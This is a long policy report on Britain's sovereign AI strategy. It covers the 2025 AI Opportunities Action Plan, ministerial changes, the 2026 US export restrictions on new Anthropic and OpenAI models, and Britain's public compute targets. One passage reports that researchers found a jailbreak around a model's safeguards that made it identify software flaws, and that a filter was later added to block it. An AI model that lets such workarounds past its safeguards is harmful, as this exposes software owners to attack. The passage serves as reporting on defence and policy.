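# UK sovereign AI policy and the 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan

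## What the Action Plan proposed and how the government took it up

In January 2025 the British government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations on how Britain should build, attract and use artificial intelligence. Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, wrote it, and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, endorsed it the same day. Much of the plan concerns fairly ordinary matters such as data centres, university places and government procurement. It also has a larger ambition, now called sovereign AI, for Britain to hold its own stake in the most advanced systems and not simply buy them from abroad. It is much less clear what that stake would consist of.

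Clifford had held several public roles before he wrote the plan. He became the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science, in July 2022, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2023) lists him as a director of Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found startups, and as the prime minister's representative for the 2023 AI Safety Summit. He was also vice chair of the advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, science and technology secretary in the new Labour government, told Parliament in *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025) that he had commissioned the plan from Clifford in July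 2024.

### Three uneven parts

*AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Clifford, 2025) groups its recommendations under three goals. Thirty concern "foundations", which are computing power, data, skilled people and regulation. Nineteen concern adoption, mostly in the public sector, where Clifford wanted departments to find useful AI tools, pilot them quickly and spread the ones that work. He writes that adoption could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030, but this figure deserves some caution because its source is *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, a report by the consultancy Public First. The third goal, "homegrown AI", has only one recommendation, number 50, and most of the argument about sovereignty depends on it.

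Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The AI stack is the set of layers that an AI service depends on: energy, chips, data centres, models and applications. A country can be strong in one of these layers while having nothing in another.

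### Whose compute?

Clifford wanted the government to secure three kinds of compute:

- *Sovereign compute* is compute that the public sector owns or allocates. Its purpose is to let the government direct chips quickly to national priorities, to let academics and startups train models, and to keep critical services supplied "in times of market disruption".
- *Domestic compute* stands in Britain, but private companies own and run it. Clifford expected jobs, investment and new service businesses to follow from it, and he thought foreign capital essential to building it.
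- *International compute* lies in other countries. British researchers would reach it through agreements with like-minded governments and through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, Europe's shared supercomputing programme.

Clifford gave no formula for the proportions of the three kinds of compute, but he wrote that the sovereign kind "will almost certainly be the smallest component". So the plan never called for the state to own most of the machines that would run Britain's AI. The definitions are also loose. Sovereign compute is "owned and/or allocated" by the public sector, so a privately owned machine counts if officials decide who uses it. Domestic compute only has to be located in Britain, so a data centre that an American company builds and runs there qualifies. Clifford wrote that domestic compute would ensure Britain's economic security, yet he relied on sovereign compute, the smallest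 of the three, to keep critical services running in a disruption.

Clifford therefore first recommended a long-term infrastructure plan, due within six months and backed by a ten-year investment commitment. He then asked for a twentyfold expansion by 2030 of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the publicly funded set of AI supercomputers open to approved researchers and firms. He wanted programme directors with considerable autonomy, like those at the American defence research agency DARPA, to allocate large shares of the new capacity to a few projects, because even a large amount of compute achieves little if it is spread thinly.

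The main instrument for domestic compute is the AI Growth Zone, an area the government designates for AI data centres, with help on planning and power. The reasoning is that data centre companies are short of land and electricity, and will go wherever a government can supply both soonest. Clifford hoped to steer some construction towards post-industrial towns and coastal Scotland, where energy capacity already exists. He suggested Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as a pilot.

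### The argument for recommendation 50

Recommendation 50 asks for a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, with a mandate to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI. Clifford's case for it runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers trained the frontier models of 2024 with 10,000 times more computing power than those of 2019, and similar growth by 2029 is likely. If progress continues at that rate, AI will by then be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security.
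2. The people and countries that decide how these systems operate, and what values they reflect, will have huge influence over everybody else. Britain therefore needs companies of its own at the frontier.
3. Good infrastructure and wide adoption will not secure this, because most advanced economies will soon be doing much the same.
4. The leading firms are so far ahead that the market alone will not pay for a new challenger, especially in the next two or three years.
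5. The state must therefore step in, and behave more like Japan's MITI or Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s than like a believer in the "invisible hand".

The unit would make concentrated bets on research areas it judged strategically important. It could invest directly, form joint ventures, find sites for compute, open up valuable public data, help bring in founders and researchers from overseas, and put companies in touch with the national security services. In exchange, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how companies govern frontier AI.

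Clifford called the whole programme an "asymmetric bet", arguing that a country without a stake in AI loses a great deal if AI keeps advancing, while the investment still pays off if progress slows. That seems right for data centres, skills and adoption, which are useful with today's models, but it is much less convincing for a national champion. Money put into a frontier developer that fails to catch up is mostly lost, whatever happens to AI in general, and the plan does not estimate what the attempt would cost. The argument that Britain needs its own frontier companies because AI will matter enormously also leaves out the possibility of dependable access to someone else's models, which is what most of the later disagreement is about.

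The Action Plan is also unclear about what a champion is. In his opening section, Clifford wrote that Britain "should be the best state partner to those building frontier AI", and in the next sentence that it should aim for "true national champions at critical layers of the AI stack". These are different policies, because a state partner helps whichever companies are ahead, in practice American ones, while a government with champions backs British firms, perhaps against those same companies. The final section refers to champions "at the frontier of AI capabilities", which is a narrower target, since a British chip designer could be a champion in its layer of the stack without training a frontier model.

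Clifford's two historical models differ in the same way. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) protected and steered domestic firms, while Singapore's Economic Development Board became known for persuading foreign multinationals to set up factories there. It is unclear from Clifford's examples which model he preferred. He named Google DeepMind, American-owned since 2014, as a "local AI winner" alongside Wayve, a British developer of self-driving technology. Recommendation 50 allows the unit to help create new companies, back startups, or work with existing firms at the frontier, so a minister could do any of these and claim to be carrying out the plan.

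### What the government agreed to

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) replied on the day the plan was published, in a document with the same main title, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). It marked 47 of the 50 recommendations "Agree" and two "Partially agree", and gave no verdict on the remaining one, which concerned copyright. What DSIT promised to do varied considerably among the recommendations it agreed with.

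| Recommendation | Reply | What the department undertook |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Long-term infrastructure plan with a ten-year investment commitment | Agree | A compute strategy in spring 2025 and a ten-year "roadmap" |
| 7–12. Public and private data for AI | Agree, six times | To "explore how" to take each one forward, in identical words |
| 13. A copyright-cleared set of British media for training AI | Partially agree | To consider what role the government might have |
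| 21. Visa routes for graduates of top AI universities | Partially agree | An account in the coming Industrial Strategy; it pointed to visas that already existed |
| 24. Copyright rules on mining text and data at least as competitive as the EU's | No verdict | A consultation, already open |
| 50. A unit to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI | Agree | A new "function" to support national champions, with details by spring 2025 |

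The first row is typical of the gap, because an investment commitment binds the Treasury and a roadmap does not. In response to recommendation 50, the department listed four kinds of help for companies: compute through the Growth Zones, data, the relocation of talented people, and introductions to the national security community. The list did not include direct investment, the first item in Clifford's offer. It was not meant to be complete, and the government later provided up to £500 million. But in January 2025, ministers had agreed to a unit with no stated power to buy shares in companies.

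Starmer's foreword was bolder than the table that followed it. He wrote that countries would either make AI breakthroughs and export them or have to import them, and he placed Britain among the exporters.

### "38 of the 50"

In January 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a one-year progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), which said the government had "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions". This was the government's own assessment. The report does not further define "met" or list the 38 actions, and it refers readers to a public dashboard for details.

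The government claimed to have met its own commitments, some of which, as the table shows, were only to explore a subject or publish a document. In her foreword, Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle, shortened the claim to having "met 38 of the 50 actions", which sounds more like finished work. The report's examples are mixed. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, was running, and AI tools were assisting with a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service. But five Growth Zones had been little more than designated, and the department listed taking them "from designation to delivery" and getting the Sovereign AI Unit working among the jobs still to do.

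In 2025 the department promised to consult on a law covering the most powerful AI models, and said it intended to make the AI Security Institute a statutory body. The progress report gives the institute's new funding, £240 million, but doesn't mention either plan or copyright reform. The figure of 38 is best read as a count of administrative steps, which is a poor measure of whether Britain had gained the stake Clifford wanted.

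### New ministers, and no DSIT

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. The science department had made nearly all these commitments, and on 20 July Downing Street confirmed that it would no longer exist as a separate department, according to Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026). *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) contrasted Burnham's stated priorities of the cost of living, devolution to the regions and social care with Starmer's emphasis on growth, which Starmer had expected to come partly from AI.

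Responsibility for AI nevertheless moved closer to the prime minister. Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, according to Stanciuc's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026). The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet assigns AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. Science and innovation went to the enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), under Jonathan Reynolds. The Government Digital Service, which builds online public services, went to the culture department. The fact sheet does not list a new department for the Sovereign AI Unit or the Growth Zones.

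Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce, led by Narayan and chaired by Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) presents the Covid Vaccines Taskforce as the model for a small unit with real authority that answers directly to the prime minister. In January 2025, Kyle had made the same comparison for the unit in recommendation 50.

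Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, was unpersuaded. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, she pointed out that Narayan now has responsibilities in two departments, and that neither houses the Government Digital Service or the in-house team that builds AI tools for officials. The digital service had struggled to change other departments when it sat in the Cabinet Office. Access to the prime minister may make up for some of this, but it does not settle who is now responsible for the 12 unfinished actions, most of which would have fallen to DSIT.

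### Clifford joins Anthropic

Clifford stepped down as the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025 but remained chair of ARIA. At the start of September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, as managing director for international affairs. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reported that he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America. He planned to keep the ARIA post.

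Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected at once. In the committee's letter to Narayan dated 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest", given how much of ARIA's research spending involves AI. She asked what assessment the government had made beforehand, what would stop commercially valuable information from leaking from the agency, and whether ministers thought any conflict was too serious to manage by recusal.

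Anthropic's main defence was that Clifford would recuse himself from any ARIA business involving the company, under terms agreed with the agency and the business department, and that ARIA's executive made the decisions on procurement and programme spending, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*. ARIA held a commercial licence with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, so the conflict was still concrete. The same article reported that nobody had accused Clifford of doing anything improper.

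He resigned from ARIA on 7 September, five days after the announcement, saying he did not want the new job to distract from the agency's work. At Reynolds's request, he agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*).

Some critics saw more in the affair than a lapse of governance. An openDemocracy opinion piece, *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI*, argues that the warm reception British technology figures gave the news shows their talk of sovereignty was empty. Congratulatory posts are weak evidence for that claim, and a job taken in 2026 is poor evidence about the motives behind a plan written in 2024. The job is, however, fairly consistent with the half of the plan that would make Britain the best state partner to whoever builds frontier AI.

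On the day of the resignation, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, asked Reynolds in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) whether the government would publish its conflict-of-interest assessment and review its rules on moves between senior public posts and large technology companies. Onwurah had asked Narayan to reply by 18 September and said she would make the reply public, but none appears to have been published by early December.

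## Build British models, back selected firms or rely on American laboratories

Nearly everybody in the British debate now wants sovereign AI, but they do not mean the same thing by it. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech she gave in April while still science secretary, Kendall (2026) said that some countries use the phrase to mean building every layer of the AI stack, and others to mean having their own institutions and rules. For Britain she defined it as "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience". Perhaps the narrowest useful definition of technology sovereignty is a country's ability to keep using and directing a technology when foreign firms or governments would prevent it. That definition does not settle what Britain would have to own. It might be enough to be a good partner to the American laboratories, or to control a few things that other countries need,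 or Britain might have to train a frontier model itself.

### The case for partnership

American companies make the best models, and Britain has no frontier model of its own. A British challenger would have to spend heavily to catch up, then spend again on the next generation. According to Computer Weekly's *Reeves speaks up about UK sovereign AI*, the market research firm Forrester considers national frontier models often unrealistic and unnecessary. On this view, the economic gains come mostly from using AI models. A bank or hospital that works faster with an American model keeps the benefit, and would lose some of it if the government steered it towards a weaker British one. Ministers accept much of this. Kendall promised to keep using the best technology, "because that is what our public services and economy demand".

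Relying on American laboratories is also the option closest to British habit. According to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), ministers' default in technology policy for two decades has been to put the relationship with Washington first.

The government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, mainly about using Claude in public services, and another with OpenAI that July, which also covered investment in British infrastructure and sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute. Neither is legally binding, so they do not oblige either company to keep a model available. The partnerships have continued, and in October 2026 the two companies offered up to £200 million in model credits to a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*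 (2026).

The larger agreement is the US–UK Tech Prosperity Deal of September 2025. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that it is also an informal memorandum and that it covers nuclear energy, quantum technology, joint AI research, common standards and the export of data centres and AI models. American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal. The preamble to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* cites the two countries' "status as most trusted security and defense partners".

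Washington suspended the deal three months later. British rules on food and industrial goods had frustrated American officials, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). Talks restarted in February 2026, but in late October the two sides still disagreed over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules, and Kirkwood called the revival partial. A dispute over food standards halted cooperation on AI, which weakens the hope that the deal will one day guarantee access to it.

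### Leverage without the whole stack

Kendall's own answer, in her speech, was to gain leverage by making Britain "a keystone in the global tech architecture", a partner that others cannot do without. The reasoning is that if American companies depend on British chip designs, or on British testing of dangerous models, cutting Britain off would hurt them too. By that logic, a medium-sized country would need to hold only a few layers of the stack and could buy the rest.

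Kendall proposed that the government back more British companies in areas of existing strength and work more closely with other "middle powers" such as Germany, France, Canada and Japan. She was especially keen on chips. Arm, based in Cambridge, designs the world's most widely used processors, and younger British firms such as Fractile and Olix are developing hardware for AI. If Britain won 5% of a market she expected to reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s, it would earn $50 billion a year. Kendall did not explain why 5% was likely, so the $50 billion figure is not a forecast. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) followed in June and took the same approach, building on British strength in selected technologies and relying on trusted partners for the rest.

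Public money does not automatically produce selective strength. The Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge argues that British AI companies lack "anchor customers", large early buyers that help young firms prove their products and grow. British research then builds capabilities for overseas businesses, and public spending deepens the dependence it was supposed to reduce. If that is right, selective strength depends at least as much on what government departments buy as on what the government invests.

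### Who wants a British model?

The idea of a national model predates the Action Plan. In 2023, executives and politicians discussed a British rival to ChatGPT, nicknamed "BritGPT". That April, ministers gave £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce whose brief included sovereign capability, but the taskforce turned to safety testing and eventually became the AI Security Institute.

The argument has since moved from prestige to security. George Williamson, who runs the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, wants Britain to have its own AI so that it does not depend on foreign systems that others could cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). Cosine, a British AI company, has the most concrete plan. In June 2026 it signed up BT, HSBC, BAE and others to build Lumen Sovereign, which it describes as a British frontier model and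 intends to train on Isambard-AI (Constantin, 2026, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*).

Cosine also signed the open letter that reached Andy Burnham and Kanishka Narayan at the end of September, asking for at least £20 billion over five years. Newspapers reported it as a demand for sovereign AI, with most of the money intended for infrastructure rather than a model. *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted public investment, procurement guarantees and co-investment for compute, power, data centres and networks. They also wanted changes to planning and energy policy, a faster procurement route for urgent national priorities, and financial backing for "UK-led model development".

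The signatories include Telefónica Tech, Leonardo, Sopra Steria and HPE, which belong to Spanish, Italian, French and American groups, so "sovereign" in the letter cannot mean wholly British-owned. Several signatories sell the infrastructure and services they asked the government to fund. They may still be right about the risk, but their commercial interest is a reason to look for other evidence on the cost.

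Some people who want a frontier model outside American control would rather build it with other countries than in Britain alone. Researchers at the Oxford Martin School propose that Britain share the cost by joining Canada, France, Japan and South Korea in an international consortium, modelled on CERN or Airbus, to develop the next generation of advanced AI. No middle power is likely to reach the frontier alone, according to the school's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

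### Nineteen days without Fable 5

These positions differ first on whether Britain can count on access to American models. Nobody had much evidence on this until the summer of 2026, when the American government restricted two companies' newest models within a fortnight.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | Anthropic's Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restriction | On general release from 9 June | With selected cybersecurity partners from 9 June | Not yet released |
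| Government action | Export-control letter, 12 June | The same letter | White House request, reported on 25 June |
| Who went without | Every customer, American or foreign | Every partner | Everyone except about 20 approved companies |
| How it ended | Controls lifted on 30 June; available worldwide on 1 July | Some American organisations back from 26 June; controls lifted on 30 June | General release on 9 July |

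Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way round those safeguards, called a jailbreak, and got Fable 5 to identify software flaws. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites an administration official as saying that the government first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. When that failed, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users within hours.

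Anthropic disputed the danger. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws in Anthropic's own tests. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and promised the American government earlier access to future models. SC Magazine UK reported that Fable 5 returned after the introduction of nationality checks, but Anthropic mentions no such checks in its account and says the model returned to users globally.

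The legal basis for the controls was weak. Lutnick's department used an "is informed" letter, which lets officials privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied to all foreign nationals. The letter also relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. A transaction counts as an export to a foreigner inside the United States only if it releases the technology itself, and a person who types a question into Fable 5 never receives its code or trained parameters. Legion, a legal AI startup whose Canadian developers had lost access, sued on 23 June, and Washington lifted the controls a week later.

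The doubtful legal basis of these letters does little to protect customers when the company complies at once. The letters can also be issued quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, said they do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. This was the first time the government had made such a request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed but objected to the arrangement as a "long-term default", Fortune (2026) reported. Trump's executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing. When the wider launch went ahead, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That may be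 formally true, but OpenAI had still waited before launching the model more widely.

Britain got no special treatment. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying for an exemption, and that a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance". The quote comes from one anonymous source, but events supported it, since Fable 5 came back for every country at the same time.

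The same article describes hospitals, financial firms and government researchers whose tools stopped without warning. But Fable 5 had been on general release for only three days, too short a time for many organisations to come to depend on it. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. The systems most exposed were probably those that switch to the newest model automatically. Britain lost the best available model for 19 days and waited 13 days longer than the approved companies for another model. The episode shows that Washington can cut off an ally overnight and will not make exceptions on request, but it is much weaker evidence of how Britain would cope with a long or general shutdown.

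### What the committee concluded

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (2026) on 7 July, two days before GPT-5.6 went on general release. *Science diplomacy* warns that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies". Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, told the Commons that the Anthropic order proved "there is actually a kill switch", according to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026).

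The committee challenged Kendall's approach. Onwurah said that leverage "may not be sufficient" and that Britain risked losing access "at the whim of its partners", according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. But she did not ask for a national model. She told the Commons that the committee wanted the government to define sovereignty, identify the dependencies in its supply chains, and use the results to guide investment and procurement. The committee also wanted specialist funds for growing companies. The government already sorted technologies into those it would own, those it would collaborate on and those it would secure access to. Onwurah thought this was a useful start, but too general to guide decisions.

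She suspected that ministers had avoided specifics for fear of showing competitors where Britain was weak. She argued that China and Russia probably know about these weaknesses already, but that British startups do not know what the government wants to buy. Her argument seems right, at least for procurement.

Ministers' position had shifted slightly by 8 July, when Kendall told the committee that she would like sovereign capability in frontier models, chips and compute. In April she had spoken of chips and companies, and had not asked for a British frontier model. Her department had less than two weeks left after the July session, so it is hard to know how much influence her list had.

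The Oxford researchers, who briefed MPs in the same week, also warned that a foreign owner, or its government, could make servers on British soil unusable. They estimate that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI compute but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. They therefore asked for both the shared model and sovereign control of the compute behind critical national functions. Control of that compute would be useful whichever model Britain ran.

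### Does an interruption mean Britain should build?

An interruption in access to an American model would justify building a British frontier model only if cheaper precautions would fail and the British model would be good enough to serve as a replacement.

The cheapest precaution is an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download and run on their own machines. The American government cannot switch off a copy already on a British server. *Sovereign AI is no longer a nice to have* (Liu, 2026) reports that companies are increasingly adding such models to their supply, partly to save money. But some of the strongest, including the Kimi models, are Chinese, and a hospital or defence contractor may not trust them. Developers could also stop publishing new open-weight models. Somebody also has to own the servers, so the Oxford researchers' 0.1% figure matters here too. Still,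 Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the task that alarmed the American government, so for some work the loss in quality would be small.

Contracts with several suppliers would protect against a company that fails, raises its prices or changes its terms, but much less against a government that restricts access. In the last days of June, Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models were restricted at the same time, so a British firm with contracts at both would have had access to neither. It could have fallen back on older models from either company, although Greenberg Traurig warns that firms may have to repeat their validation and compliance checks before switching.

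A treaty could bind Washington in a way that the present memoranda do not, and nobody has tried one. But governments usually keep a national security exception in trade agreements, and national security was the reason given in June. Britain would probably also have to concede something in return, perhaps its digital services tax. A European agreement would not fill the gap, because Europe has the same problem. In November, Britain and the EU put forward a "digital partnership" covering AI, according to *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (Shepherd, 2026). But in September the EU's cybersecurity agency still had no access to Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's next restricted model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

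The objection to leverage is that Britain already had some in June, and it made no difference. Arm is mostly owned by SoftBank, a Japanese investor, so ministers could not easily threaten to withhold its designs. The AI Security Institute seemed to give Britain more leverage, since it had tested an earlier Mythos model in April. But Anthropic declined to give it Mythos 5.1 before the launch on 1 September, while letting similar American organisations test the model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times.

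Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, expects more of this because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He wrote on LinkedIn, as The Next Web reported, that any British strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute for more than two years "is unserious". He was giving a personal view of one policy and did not call for a British model. Kendall's programme gives Britain nothing to use in the short term. Defenders of leverage could reply, perhaps rightly, that it was only months old and needs a decade.

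Building British models would still leave Britain dependent on American hardware. Isambard-AI, on which Cosine plans to train, runs on American chips, and Washington has controlled chip exports for far longer than it has controlled models. A finished British model on British servers would be safe from a sudden order, but so would a downloaded open-weight model, at a fraction of the cost. Building would, however, let Britain inspect and direct the model's training, and would offer some protection if other countries stopped publishing open-weight models. An international consortium would share the cost, but five governments would have to agree on who gets access in a crisis, and Britain could not settle that question with one government.

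The events of summer 2026 are a good reason for critical services to set up and test open-weight fallbacks on machines that Britain controls, but a much weaker reason to build a national frontier model. The case for a national model could become stronger if American restrictions began to last for months, or if the models that foreigners cannot use became much more capable than those they can. Mythos 5.1 may be an early sign of such a gap, but it is a single specialised model.

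### The October Budget

On 26 October, two days before the Budget, technology executives were still asking the chancellor, John Healey, for a comprehensive sovereign strategy (Koopman, 2026, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*). Healey promised an approach built on security and sovereignty, and a package of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*). Most of the larger items were for security: £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The Sovereign AI Fund received an extra £60 million, and chip design in Edinburgh also received new money.

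The September letter had asked for an average of £4 billion a year. Healey's whole package was less than a fifth of that, so he did not accept the signatories' case. His decision to fund chips, selected companies and the testing of other people's models was closest to Kendall's position. In the Treasury's announcement, Narayan said that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". The same announcement welcomed the credits from OpenAI and Anthropic as a vote of confidence in Britain. Ministers can reasonably want both less reliance on foreign technology and support from American companies, but they have not said which services must keep running if the American models become unavailable again. No broader sovereignty strategy appears to have followed by early December.

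## What Britain's public computing power and investment fund can support

The British state's two main tools for building AI at home are the supercomputers of the AI Research Resource and the Sovereign AI Unit's investment fund. Both are running, but they are small compared with the computing power and capital of the American companies at the frontier. Ministers haven't published this comparison, though they have published most of the figures needed to make it.

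### Isambard-AI and the Cambridge machines

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, supplies most of the resource's capacity. It cost £225 million and opened on 17 July 2025, according to the university's *UK's most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol*. It contains 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, each combining an ordinary processor with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI work. The university's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* reports that it is housed in prefabricated modules resembling large shipping containers and went from confirmed funding to full operation in under two years. It draws about 5 megawatts, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA unveils UK's fastest and one of the world's most efficient supercomputers*, while the biggest technology companies' systems can use gigawatts.

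NVIDIA said Isambard-AI had more computing power than all other British supercomputers combined. The TOP500 ranking of the world's supercomputers (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026) placed it 13th in June 2026, down from 11th the previous November. Germany's JUPITER, which uses the same NVIDIA chip, came fifth and was more than four times as fast. Many of the largest private AI clusters are missing from the ranking, so Isambard-AI's true position is probably lower.

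Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, is older than Isambard-AI and provided about 2 of the 23 AI exaFLOPS the two machines had when Isambard-AI launched. In January 2026 the government provided £36 million to make the Cambridge centre six times as powerful, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). The resulting machine, Zenith, uses chips from AMD, NVIDIA's American rival, and the university launched it in June. If "six times" refers to Dawn's AI exaFLOPS, the whole resource now has roughly 33.

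Approved users pay nothing for public computing power, and DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) sets out three ways to get access. Academics, public bodies and companies can apply for short projects through a general track with a fairly light application. Larger scientific programmes, in fields such as fusion, materials and medicine, compete in themed calls for longer allocations. The AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit have reserved capacity, which they allocate themselves.

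DSIT described its approach as "inclusivity, but not equality", meaning anyone eligible may apply but a few ambitious projects will get most of the computing time. Clifford had asked for much the same. The roadmap does not give each track's share of that time, so it is hard to tell how much university researchers lose when the Sovereign AI Unit supports another company. More than 80 teams had applied to use Isambard-AI by the day it opened.

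### The twentyfold target

The roadmap commits the government to raising the AI Research Resource from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030. An AI exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second at low numerical precision, which is sufficient for AI work. DSIT does not say which precision, but it can be inferred from the chips' speed. Divided among 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, 21 exaFLOPS is nearly 3.9 petaFLOPS (million billion calculations per second) per chip. NVIDIA rates the GH200 at that speed only for 8-bit numbers with "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips half the multiplications because engineers have set the values involved to zero.

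Developers more often train large models with 16-bit numbers and no sparsity. Measured that way, Isambard-AI's peak is about 5.4 exaFLOPS. It reached 0.22 exaFLOPS on the TOP500 test, which uses 64-bit numbers, as much scientific simulation does. All three figures are correct, but ministers quote only the largest in their speeches. The choice of precision will matter again in 2030, because newer chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, roughly twice as fast as with 8-bit ones. If officials switched to 4-bit figures, the resource could reach 420 exaFLOPS with about half the real expansion.

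The twentyfold expansion should require much less than twenty times the spending. In footnotes to the Action Plan, Clifford assumed that by 2030 each pound spent on GPUs would buy eight times as much computation, and that the same computation would need a quarter of the power. Spending would then rise by a factor of 2.5 (20 ÷ 8) and power by a factor of 5 (20 ÷ 4). Starting from Isambard-AI, that comes to roughly £560 million and 25 megawatts. The target looks affordable because the roadmap allows over £1 billion, which leaves room for buildings, staff and chips bought before prices have fallen that far.

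It is much less clear that the target is adequate. In another footnote, Clifford assumes that computing requirements grow fourfold every year, which is about 1,000-fold over five years. A resource that grows twentyfold over the same period ends up with a fiftieth of its original share of frontier computing. Twentyfold growth covers only a little more than two years of the assumed increase. Clifford wrote that Britain had to "run to stand still", but on his own assumption the planned growth would be too slow to keep up.

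His fourfold figure is close to the historical trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. In the roadmap, DSIT forecasts that demand for compute at the frontier will rise 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. That requires growth of more than sixfold a year, and would leave the resource, even after a twentyfold expansion, with one five-hundredth of its original share. DSIT's figure may include the compute for running models as well as training them, which could explain part of the difference. The roadmap does not compare the 10,000-fold forecast with the twentyfold target, though they appear only a few pages apart.

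One reasonable defence of the target is that most scientists do not need a frontier-sized machine. A team modelling proteins would get twenty times more capacity whatever OpenAI does. That is a good case for a research facility, but it would not put Britain at the frontier. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, about 360 times as much as the British expansion would need.

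### What Isambard-AI could train

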